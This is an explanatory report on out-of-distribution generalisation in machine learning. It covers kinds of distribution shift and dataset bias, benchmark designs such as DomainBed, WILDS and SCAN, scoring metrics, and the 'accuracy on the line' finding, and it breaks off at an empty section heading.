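# Out-of-distribution generalisation as a test of learned models, and where missing data defeats it

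## What it means to generalise, and the ways training data can be biased

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a learned model to make good predictions on data that differ systematically from its training data. Machine-learning researchers test for it because the conditions in which people use a model rarely match those in its training data exactly. For example, a hospital may install software trained on another hospital's scans, or a weather model may have to forecast a storm stronger than any in its archive. Good predictions on such unfamiliar data sometimes show that flaws in the training data did no lasting harm. Whether they do depends on what the flaws were, and on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

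### Risk, and what a random test split measures

A learned model is a function $f$ that an algorithm fits to examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules written by a programmer. Each example pairs an input $x$ (such as a chest X-ray) with a label $y$ (pneumonia or no pneumonia). The algorithm fits $f$ to the training set, and the developers score the finished model on the test set, which contains separate examples they held back.

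A *distribution* specifies how often each combination of input and label turns up in a given source. Let $P$ be the distribution behind the training data and $Q$ the distribution that the model meets in use. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on the error in each prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a model is its average loss under a distribution:

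$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is just the error rate. The people who depend on a model care about $R_Q$.

Developers usually estimate $R_P$ by shuffling their data, training on one part and averaging the loss over the rest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the spread of this practice to the late 1980s. After years of grand promises about artificial intelligence had come to little, DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted a format of fixed problems, public training data and scoring on held-out examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka also explain that for the test average to be a valid estimate of risk, the test data must be independent of the model (so nobody may train on them), the examples must be independent samples from a single distribution,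 and there must be enough of them.

Those conditions do not involve $Q$. Shuffling makes both parts of the data samples of $P$, so a larger test set estimates $R_P$ more precisely but does not reduce the uncertainty about $R_Q$. Inferring $R_Q$ from $R_P$ requires a further assumption about how $Q$ relates to $P$.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example of how good results on a random split can fail to carry over to real use. A start-up that some of the textbook's writers advised was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men's blood was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students instead. A classifier could tell the students' samples from the patients' almost perfectly, and testing it on a random split would have confirmed this. But the students differed from the patients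 in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking as well as in health, and most of those other differences would disappear among the people who would actually take the test.

### How training and use can differ

Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ counts as a distribution shift. Dive into Deep Learning sorts shifts by which part of the distribution moves and which part stays put:

- In *covariate shift* the inputs change while the relation of label to input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A model learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons.
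- In *label shift* the frequencies of the labels change while each label's typical inputs, $P(x \mid y)$, stay the same. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change.
- In *concept shift* the relation of label to input itself changes. The same fizzy drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States.

Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable. The textbook gives the example of a world in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog". Nobody could detect this change from the pictures alone. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. We can therefore say whether a model generalises only after specifying the shift.

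Another way of classifying shifts relates more directly to biased data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *diversity shift* from *correlation shift*. In its example of diversity shift, the formula $y = \cos x_1 \cos x_2$ generates all the data, but the training set leaves out a region and the test points come from that region. Its example of correlation shift adds a feature that happens to equal $y$ throughout the training set but not in the test set. A model that relied on the extra feature fails, although it could have learned the cosine formula instead.

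### Support, overlap and the density ratio

"The inputs change" can mean that cartoons were rare in training, or that there were none. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce with non-zero probability. Any exact value of a continuous input such as blood pressure has probability zero, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard refinement that $x$ belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of $x$, however small, has positive probability. *Overlap* is the condition that the support of $Q$ lies inside the support of $P$, so that every input met in use could also have appeared in training. An earlier version of the paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), notes that this condition is called absolute continuity in measure theory and positivity in causal inference,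 and that some studies simply assume it.

The *density ratio* measures how much more common an input is in use than in training:

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs under $P$ and $Q$. A ratio of 2 means that the input is twice as common in use. Under covariate shift with overlap, the ratio is all a developer needs to reweight the training examples so that they stand in for $Q$. Where $p(x) = 0$ and $q(x) > 0$, the formula divides by zero. Dive into Deep Learning puts the required weight at infinity, which is no help, since there is no training example to attach it to.

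Chen and Xia prove that no amount of data from the training distribution $P$ can determine an average over inputs from outside its support. $P$ determines how labels relate to inputs only where it puts some probability. Two accounts of that relation can therefore agree everywhere on the support, and both fit $P$ perfectly, but contradict each other outside it. The average can take any value, depending on which account one picks.

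### Four kinds of bias

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, complain that the term "biased data" lumps together problems with different remedies. In their example, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. Her data has too few pictures of women, and the detector improves when she collects more. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes because his labels are human ratings that are biased against women.

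The most common complaint about training data is that it has too few examples of some groups. This report calls the problem *skewed proportions*, meaning that every group is present but in the wrong shares. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work showing that classifiers trained on ImageNet do worse at recognising, for example, bridegrooms in pictures from India and Pakistan. The cause can be seen in a training set described in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), which has 4,500 images of aeroplanes and cars and 500 of birds and horses. Errors on the 500 add so little to the total loss that training may never correct them.

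The problem with the hiring model is *wrong labels*. Suresh and Guttag note that if the mistakes are random, a model with enough data learns roughly what it would have learned from correct labels. More data does not correct mistakes that depend on the group. Doctors more often miss conditions in women when self-reported pain is among the symptoms, so "diagnosed with the condition" is a less accurate proxy for "has the condition" in women than in men. A test set labelled by the same doctors contains the same mistakes, so a model scores higher for repeating them.

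A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* gives an example in which 88% of the cat pictures are indoors and 88% of the dog pictures are outdoors. If there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, there are also equal numbers of indoor and outdoor scenes, so the bias shows up only when animal and setting are checked together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

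The remaining kind is *absence*, where the training data contain no example of some group or situation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, include it among their four basic types of "subpopulation shift". The other three are attribute imbalance and class imbalance, which are both skewed proportions, and spurious correlation. Wrong labels are not on their list. Formally, absence means that some attribute has probability zero in training but more than zero in the test. This definition covers the easier case for the developer, because the missing attribute appears in the test, where a failure will show up in the score.

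In a *blind spot*, a kind of input is missing from both the training data and the test data. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole picture. The training set had no such pictures, and the benchmarks presumably had few or none, or the fault would have been found sooner. Suresh and Guttag report that dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a system could fail on them and still get a good average score. Breaking that score down by group could reveal the failure, but it can't reveal a failure on a group with no test images.

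### The clinic

Suppose a clinic trains a model on 10,000 old records to predict from a patient's record whether the patient has a certain disease. The clinic's patients belong to three groups.

| Group | Share of the clinic's patients | Share of the training records | Number of training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 9,000 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 1,000 |
| C | 10% | 0% | 0 |

Yang and colleagues write such cases as mixtures. If $P_A$, $P_B$ and $P_C$ are the distributions of records within each group, then

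$$P = 0.9\,P_A + 0.1\,P_B, \qquad Q = 0.7\,P_A + 0.2\,P_B + 0.1\,P_C.$$

Writing it this way assumes that the group A patients in the archive resemble the clinic's current group A patients, and likewise for B, so that only the proportions of the groups differ. Suppose also that each record states the patient's group. Then $P$ cannot produce a group C record, and overlap fails. (If the records didn't state the group, C's patients might look just like A's on paper, and the question would be whether the same symptoms indicate the same disease in both groups.) If the clinic picks a test set at random from the same archive, it will be about 90% A and 10% B, with no C.

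The clinic's data therefore already has two of the four biases, because groups A and B appear in skewed proportions and group C is absent. It would also have wrong labels if the clinic's doctors had tended to overlook the disease in group B, and a spurious correlation if most of the sick patients had happened to go through one scanner.

### The argument from success on unfamiliar data

The case for trusting a model trained on biased data starts from a weakness of random splits. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the problem: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. A random split gives all three a high score. When the researchers moved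 the stars and moons around, a network that had learned shape would still have told them apart, but this one fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

Researchers now use out-of-distribution tests to judge what a model has learned. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) tests a model on fluid flows with boundary conditions absent from the training data, to find out whether it had learned transferable physical principles or memorised patterns in its data. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), a contest to predict the brain's responses to films, picks its winners solely by their performance outside the training distribution.

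A defender of biased data could build on this by arguing that such data do harm by offering a model shortcuts, which work only while the bias persists. On this argument, a model that still succeeds where the bias does not hold was not using the shortcut and has learned the task. It will then perform the task wherever the task is the same, so the bias in its training data no longer matters.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, argues that dataset bias is real but that its danger is exaggerated. The essay examines the story of an army neural network that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Dive into Deep Learning retells a version as fact, but the essay concludes that it probably never happened, and grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in the 1960s. The essay gives genuine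 cases of bias, including an insect classifier that relied on bubbles in the specimens' alcohol. It also cites a 2011 study in which a car recogniser trained on ImageNet dropped from 57% to 36% accuracy on another collection, a large loss but far from a total one. The essay contends that as a network trains on more data and tasks, "generalizable abstractions will tend to overwhelm the shortcuts". Mistakes in use also provide new counterexamples for the next round of training.

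One weakness in the argument is that a model can succeed on new data without having learned the task. *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models* (2026) describes networks that had to infer which magnetic spins in a simulated system influence one another from a record of how the spins behaved over time. All the designs did well on familiar systems. On unfamiliar ones, some convolutional networks drifted towards predicting that few or no spins were linked. They stayed accurate without having learned the physics, because that prediction scores well when most pairs are in fact unlinked.

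The other is the word "wherever". Suppose the clinic's model passes a demanding test on records from a second clinic, with different equipment, different doctors and equal numbers of patients from groups A and B. This shows that the model can handle skewed proportions and wasn't relying on the first clinic's scanner. But one in ten of the people it will be used on belongs to group C, and neither the training records nor either test included anyone from that group, so the tests don't show how well the model will work for them.

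## How out-of-distribution tests are built and scored

To build an out-of-distribution test, a researcher chooses a trait of the data and decides which of its values to keep out of training. The best-known tests differ mainly in the trait they use. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) expresses the procedure as two functions. The first describes each example, and the second uses the description to assign the example to a "seen" or an "unseen" set. The data are about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes, in which a model has to predict where the road users will go next. In one version, the first function scores how much danger surrounds the car and the second withholds the 15% of scenes with the highest scores, so models train on calmer traffic and are tested on more dangerous traffic.

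### Leaving out a domain

A *domain* is a body of data from one source or in one style, such as one hospital's scans. In the leave-one-domain-out design, researchers collect examples of the same task from several domains, train a model on all but one, and test it on the one left out. They repeat this with each domain left out in turn. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) turned this design into a standard testbed called DomainBed, with seven image datasets. One of them, PACS, shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.8% when photographs were left out, 88.1% for paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons.

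A pass shows that the model does not depend on peculiarities of its training domains. Whether it would cope with a fifth style depends on how closely the hidden domains resemble future ones. Four domains are a very small sample of all possible styles, however many pictures each contains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether a network should be expected to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs. A developer who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few.

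Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with more realistic shifts and official splits, so that everyone withholds the same data. The tasks include detecting tumours in tissue from a hospital outside the training set and identifying animals in pictures from new camera traps. Koh and colleagues describe training and test data as mixtures of domains, just as the clinic's records were a mixture of groups A and B, and distinguish two settings. In *domain generalisation*, none of the test domains appears in training. In *subpopulation shift*, all of them do, but in different proportions. They usually score the first by average accuracy and the second by accuracy on the worst domain, because an average would hide poor results on a small group. For instance, one model's accuracy at identifying land use from satellite images was 55.3% in the Americas and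 32.8% in Africa.

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift caused a large performance drop, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate how often a change of hospital or country reduces performance. They list several datasets they rejected because the drop was too small, including one on recognising objects for self-driving cars in different places.

### Collecting the test set again

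Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets meant to match the originals as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new pictures by repeating the original method, with the same photo-sharing site, similar upload dates and the same instructions to paid labellers. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

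To find out why, they split the change in error into three parts. Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the old test set $S$, which came from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $L_{S'}$ its error on the new test set $S'$, from a distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, which is how much years of tuning on the old test set have inflated the models' scores. The second is the *distribution gap*, the effect of any unintended difference between the old and new test sets. The third is random sampling error, which should rarely exceed one percentage point with 10,000 pictures.

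The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. They had the most tuning behind them, so they should have lost the most if tuning had caused the drop. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, a straight-line relation of the kind researchers now call "accuracy on the line". The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to the distribution gap. The new pictures were slightly harder, and when the team kept only the easiest candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

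A small, unplanned difference in how people selected pictures lowered the models' accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years. This makes other drops harder to interpret. If a model loses ten points of accuracy at a new hospital, it may have relied on a quirk of the old one, or the new hospital may have harder cases.

### Withholding a structure

Researchers can also withhold a way of combining familiar parts from training. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in an artificial language of 13 words. A model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. They trained recurrent networks, the standard design for language at the time, on several splits of the commands.

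| What they withheld | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| All commands needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two rows, the training data included the withheld command on its own and the other verbs in every combination. A person who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the networks could not. Anyone who tested them only on the random split, where their score was near-perfect, might have concluded that they had learned the language.

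A split can easily withhold less than it seems to, as the difference between "turn left" and "jump" shows. Commands such as "walk left" also require a left turn, so the training data included that action in many contexts where the phrase "turn left" did not appear. The jumping action appeared only with the bare command. When Lake and Baroni added combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 examples and 88.4% with 32.

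Even the 90% score is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the networks behind it correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", which suggests it had not learned what the words mean. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that models had to recover the command from the actions, and found that success on SCAN did not guarantee success on the reversed task. These results come from small networks from 2017 and 2018, so they are not evidence of what current language models can do. They still show that a single dataset can yield a score of 99.8% or 1.2%, depending on which examples the researcher holds back from training.

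### When the training data are secret

All these designs require the tester to know what was in the training data, which only the developer knows for most large commercial models. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) address this problem for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They look for objects that training has probably neglected because they are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. To find them, they run several image-matching models over public pictures, select the objects that these models match poorly to their names, and have people check the results. Ten current models did markedly worse on the roughly 40,000 resulting yes-or-no questions than on ordinary ones, even when the objects belonged to common categories.

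Part of that drop comes from the method, since examples chosen because some models find them hard are likely to be hard for other models too. Lin and colleagues report that their examples have negligible overlap with the training data of models whose data are public. But their procedure directly selects only for examples that similar models find hard, which is different from selecting for examples unlike the training data.

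Testing a model on events after its training date avoids the problem, because no archive can contain the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional human forecasters answer the same questions about the future. Metaculus reports that 173 bots made forecasts on 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 round. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

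The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation from question to question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so this set of questions can't show whether one team is better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots. On ForecastBench, a similar test, AI models have probably caught up with "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

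A good score on future events rules out memorised answers. It is weaker evidence that a model can handle a future unlike the past, because most events in any summer resemble those of earlier summers.

### Four scores that can disagree

Suppose a model has accuracy $a_0$ on in-distribution data and accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_k$ on $k$ test domains of equal size. Let $b_g$ be its accuracy on all test examples from group $g$. The usual scores are

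$$\bar a = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k} a_d, \qquad \text{gap} = a_0 - \bar a, \qquad \min_{d} a_d, \qquad \min_{g} b_g,$$

which are the average out-of-distribution accuracy, the gap to in-distribution accuracy, worst-domain accuracy and worst-group accuracy.

They can conflict. Suppose the clinic tests two candidate models on the same 1,000 patients, 500 from each of two outside hospitals. Group A contains 900 of these patients and group B contains 100.

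| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 95% | 86% |
| First hospital | 94% | 84% |
| Second hospital | 76% | 82% |
| **Average out-of-distribution accuracy** | **85%** | 83% |
| **Gap** | 10 points | **3 points** |
| **Worst-domain accuracy** | 76% | **82%** |
| Group A | 90% | 84% |
| Group B | 40% | 74% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 40% | **74%** |

Model 1 has the better average, but Model 2 scores better on every other measure. Model 1's lead also depends on the mix of patients in the test. The clinic's own patients include seven from group A for every two from group B, and with those weights Model 1's average drops to 78.9% and Model 2's to 81.8%. Group C has no test patients, so it cannot count towards worst-group accuracy.

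Such reversals happen in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare ordinary training with an earlier specialised method on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. Ordinary training has the higher average, 77.4% against 75.9%, but a lower score on its worst collection, 63.3% against 67.6%. *Position* (2026) reports a more extreme case from HELM Lite, a public leaderboard that scores 54 language models on ten tasks. None of the five models with the highest averages is among the five with the highest scores on their weakest task. This is partly because of how the tasks are scored. The weakest task is typically translation, which HELM scores by a measure of word overlap that stays low even for good translations, so ranking models by their weakest task is nearly the same as ranking them by translation. On a second leaderboard, with 22 models, the two rankings mostly agreed.

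The gap is the easiest of the four to misread, because a model that performs badly on familiar data can still have a small gap. In one of Navarro and colleagues' driving tests, a crude predictor that ignored both the map and other road users missed the true end point by 11.4 metres on familiar scenes and 12.8 on unfamiliar ones, an increase of 12%. Wayformer, a much better model, went from 2.4 to 2.9 metres, an increase of 21%. By that measure the crude predictor is more robust, although its errors are over four times as large. Navarro and colleagues therefore report two numbers, one for how much a model improves on the crude predictor and one for how well it maintains its own performance under the shift.

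The gap, in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy, also mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model whose accuracy rose from 29.3% to 64.7% on the in-distribution tasks and from 53.3% to 63.0% on the out-of-distribution tasks, which were easier at the start. The gap therefore went from −24 points to nearly +2, which looks like a loss of robustness even though the model improved on both.

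Training a reference model on the hidden domain itself shows what score is possible there. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that combine video, sound and other signals. On video and sound from one hidden kitchen, a model with ordinary training recognised 57.5% of the actions. A model trained on that kitchen's own data reached only 60.2%, so the change of kitchen lowered accuracy by less than three points. For motors running under one hidden operating condition, a model with ordinary training diagnosed 42.3% of faults correctly and the reference model 99.8%, so nearly all of the errors came from the shift.

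### Choosing a model with the test set

Before training, developers have to fix many settings, such as the learning rate. Usually they train a batch of candidates with different settings and keep the best one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 candidates per algorithm for each hidden domain and compared three ways of choosing among them:

- by accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains;
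- by accuracy on each training domain in turn, after training on the others;
- by accuracy on examples from the hidden test domain, which they call the "oracle" method and do not accept as a valid way to benchmark.

The choice of selection method matters most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. One algorithm, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features that support the same final classifier in every training domain. It scored 51.8% under the first method, level with ordinary training at 52.0%, and 70.2% under the oracle method, where ordinary training scored 58.5%. A researcher who tuned on the test domain without disclosing it would have reported a gain of about 12 points over ordinary training, even though the first method shows no gain.

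Using the test set to choose a model makes the model's score on it misleading, partly because of luck. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and the test has 500 records. Each score then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500}$, or about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 74% on average, purely by chance. A larger test set reduces this effect, but even with unlimited data, the developers would be using labels from the new distribution to pick the model that suits it best. The test would no longer measure how well the model handles a shift it wasn't selected for, and a good score at one hospital would be poor evidence of how the model will perform at the next.

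Tuning on an out-of-distribution test gives developers information that their training data lack, so this worry still applies even though a decade of tuning on the same ImageNet test pictures did no visible damage. Those pictures came from the same distribution as the training data, so a setting that helped on the test probably helped on similar pictures in general.

A stricter design keeps the ordinary training and validation sets but uses a test set that differs from the training data as much as the task allows, and uses it only once. If the task is to describe what a program will do, given its code, the developers could train on Python and C++, tune with some Lisp added, and run the final test entirely in Java. Like an ordinary test set, the Java test would detect overfitting to a particular sample, but it would also detect overfitting to the distribution behind the sample, where the model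 has learned patterns specific to a few languages instead of how programs run.

How far the test data may differ from the training data depends on what the developers need the model for. If they need it only for Python, a failure on Java is irrelevant, and they should test it on Python code in a very different style. Once they have tuned the model against its results on a test set, that set becomes another validation set, so they need several test sets in reserve. Forecasting tournaments come close to this arrangement because each question expires when the event happens.

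The design is demanding, and public benchmarks can hardly follow it because they exist to let many teams compare scores over several years. A test far from the training data also differs from it in only one particular way. Success on Java is little evidence of success on programs a hundred times longer than any in training. Developers can also test only the parts of a task they have thought of, so a clinic that has overlooked group C would leave it out of this test too.

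### Plain training against specialised methods

DomainBed became famous for finding that methods designed to improve generalisation had little or no advantage over plain training. Plain training, or *empirical risk minimisation*, pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average loss. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods meant to generalise better, for example by forcing a network to represent every domain in a similar way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare plain training with eight of these methods under equal conditions. When they selected models using the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. Whichever selection method they used, no specialised method's average was more than one point above that of plain training.

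"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that plain training had never been tested fairly. With a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, it beat the best published results the paper compared it with on four standard datasets. The average across all seven datasets slightly understates the differences between algorithms. When models were selected by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, every algorithm scored about 98% on one dataset and about 52% on another, so only the other five could show differences between them.

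Dong and colleagues asked the same question in 2026, with 7,402 networks and newer methods for combining several kinds of signal. They call the gains over plain training marginal. That fits their results on judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%, but it fits their results on motor faults less well, where the best method scored 78.2% and plain training 69.9%. More seriously, the rankings do not carry over from one task to another. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound beat plain training by five points there, but came last on motor faults, below plain training.

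Wang and colleagues report a larger advantage for a specialised method. They trained their language model to write down a general rule from a few worked examples before it saw the question, and rewarded rules that led to correct answers. The trained model scored the 63.0% on unfamiliar tasks mentioned above. More conventional training across tasks, with the same computing budget, reached only 28.7%, below the untrained model's 53.3%. Specialised methods can therefore beat plain training by a wide margin, but the evidence from 2026 is of little use for predicting when.

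### Moving a medical model between trials

In medicine, a random split is often the only test used on a model, because data on treatment outcomes are scarce. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) checked how informative such a test is for models that predict which patients with schizophrenia will improve on antipsychotic drugs. They obtained data from five trials through an archive at Yale, with usable data on 1,513 patients. One trial covered adults in a first episode of the illness, two covered adults with chronic illness, one covered older adults and one covered teenagers. All five measured symptoms on the same scale.

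The models used 217 pieces of information from the start of each trial, including age, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would meet a standard definition of remission after four weeks. Chekroud and colleagues fitted the models with the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors towards zero. They scored each model by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on patients who reached remission and its accuracy on those who did not. About a third of the patients reached remission, so a model that always predicted "no remission" would be right 66% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as random guessing.

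| Test patients | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurs between the first two rows and is ordinary overfitting, which a random split detects. Only testing on the other trials could reveal the remaining drop from 0.60 to 0.54, which removes more than half of the models' advantage over guessing.

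Groups missing from the training data, such as teenagers when a model is trained only on adults, can't fully explain the failures, because the models did little better between the most similar trials. The three successful pairings all involved the three trials of adults aged 18 and over, but the pattern did not hold consistently when the researchers defined improvement differently. Training on four trials at once worked no better than training on one, and random forests, which can pick up more complicated patterns, failed in the same way.

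Chekroud and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The trials may not have collected the information that matters most, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcomes may depend on how each trial recruited and treated its patients. Such conditions are the same for everyone within a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effect. Ordinary clinics probably differ even more than these trials did, since large drug companies and research contractors ran all five under controlled conditions.

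## What familiar-data accuracy says about unfamiliar data

Every model was less accurate on the new ImageNet pictures, but the models' ranking hardly changed, so a model's score on the old pictures was a good guide to its score on the new ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in so many other tests that many researchers took it as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Later work has cast doubt on that conclusion, mostly by examining the results that the average scores combine.

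### A line through hundreds of models

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models. For each test, they trained many models on one source of data, varying the design, settings and amount of training data. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out examples from that source and on examples from a different one. They then plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical.

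Theory gave little reason to expect a pattern. The classical guarantees have the form

$$|a_{\text{in}}(f) - a_{\text{out}}(f)| \le d(P, Q),$$

where $a_{\text{in}}$ and $a_{\text{out}}$ are the two accuracies and $d$ is a distance between the distributions. When the distance is large, this lets a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data have almost any accuracy on unfamiliar data. The points nevertheless fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a remade version called CIFAR-10.2, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy ($R^2 = 0.997$). For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, $R^2$ was 0.984. Old methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along the line but not off it.

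The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so on an ordinary scale the relation has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the *probit transform*, $\Phi^{-1}$, which is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ of the standard normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The fitted line is then

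$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{out}}) = \alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{in}}) + \beta.$$

For CIFAR-10.2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give a slope $\alpha$ of 0.768 and an intercept $\beta$ of −0.287. Take a model with 90% accuracy on the original test. Its transformed accuracy is 1.282, the line gives $0.768 \times 1.282 - 0.287 = 0.697$, and $\Phi(0.697)$ is 75.7%. The same calculation for other models gives:

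| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy the line predicts on CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64.0% |
| 90% | 75.7% |
| 95% | 83.6% |
| 99% | 93.3% |

Going from 95% to 99% on the old test is worth nearly ten points on the new one.

*Effective robustness* is a model's height above the line, usually in percentage points:

$$\rho(f) = a_{\text{out}}(f) - \Phi\big(\alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{in}}(f)) + \beta\big).$$

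Suppose one model scores 90% on the old test and 80% on the new one, and another scores 95% and 82%. The line predicts new-test scores of 75.7% and 83.6%, so their effective robustness is +4.3 and −1.6 points. The second model is still more accurate on the new pictures, so effective robustness is a poor way to decide which model to install. It is useful for judging a training method, because it separates a gain specific to unfamiliar data from the gain that any improvement in the model would bring.

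Some tests produced no such line. Tumour-detection models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue from an unseen one. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the pattern. On animal photographs from new camera traps, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

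### Why the line looked reassuring

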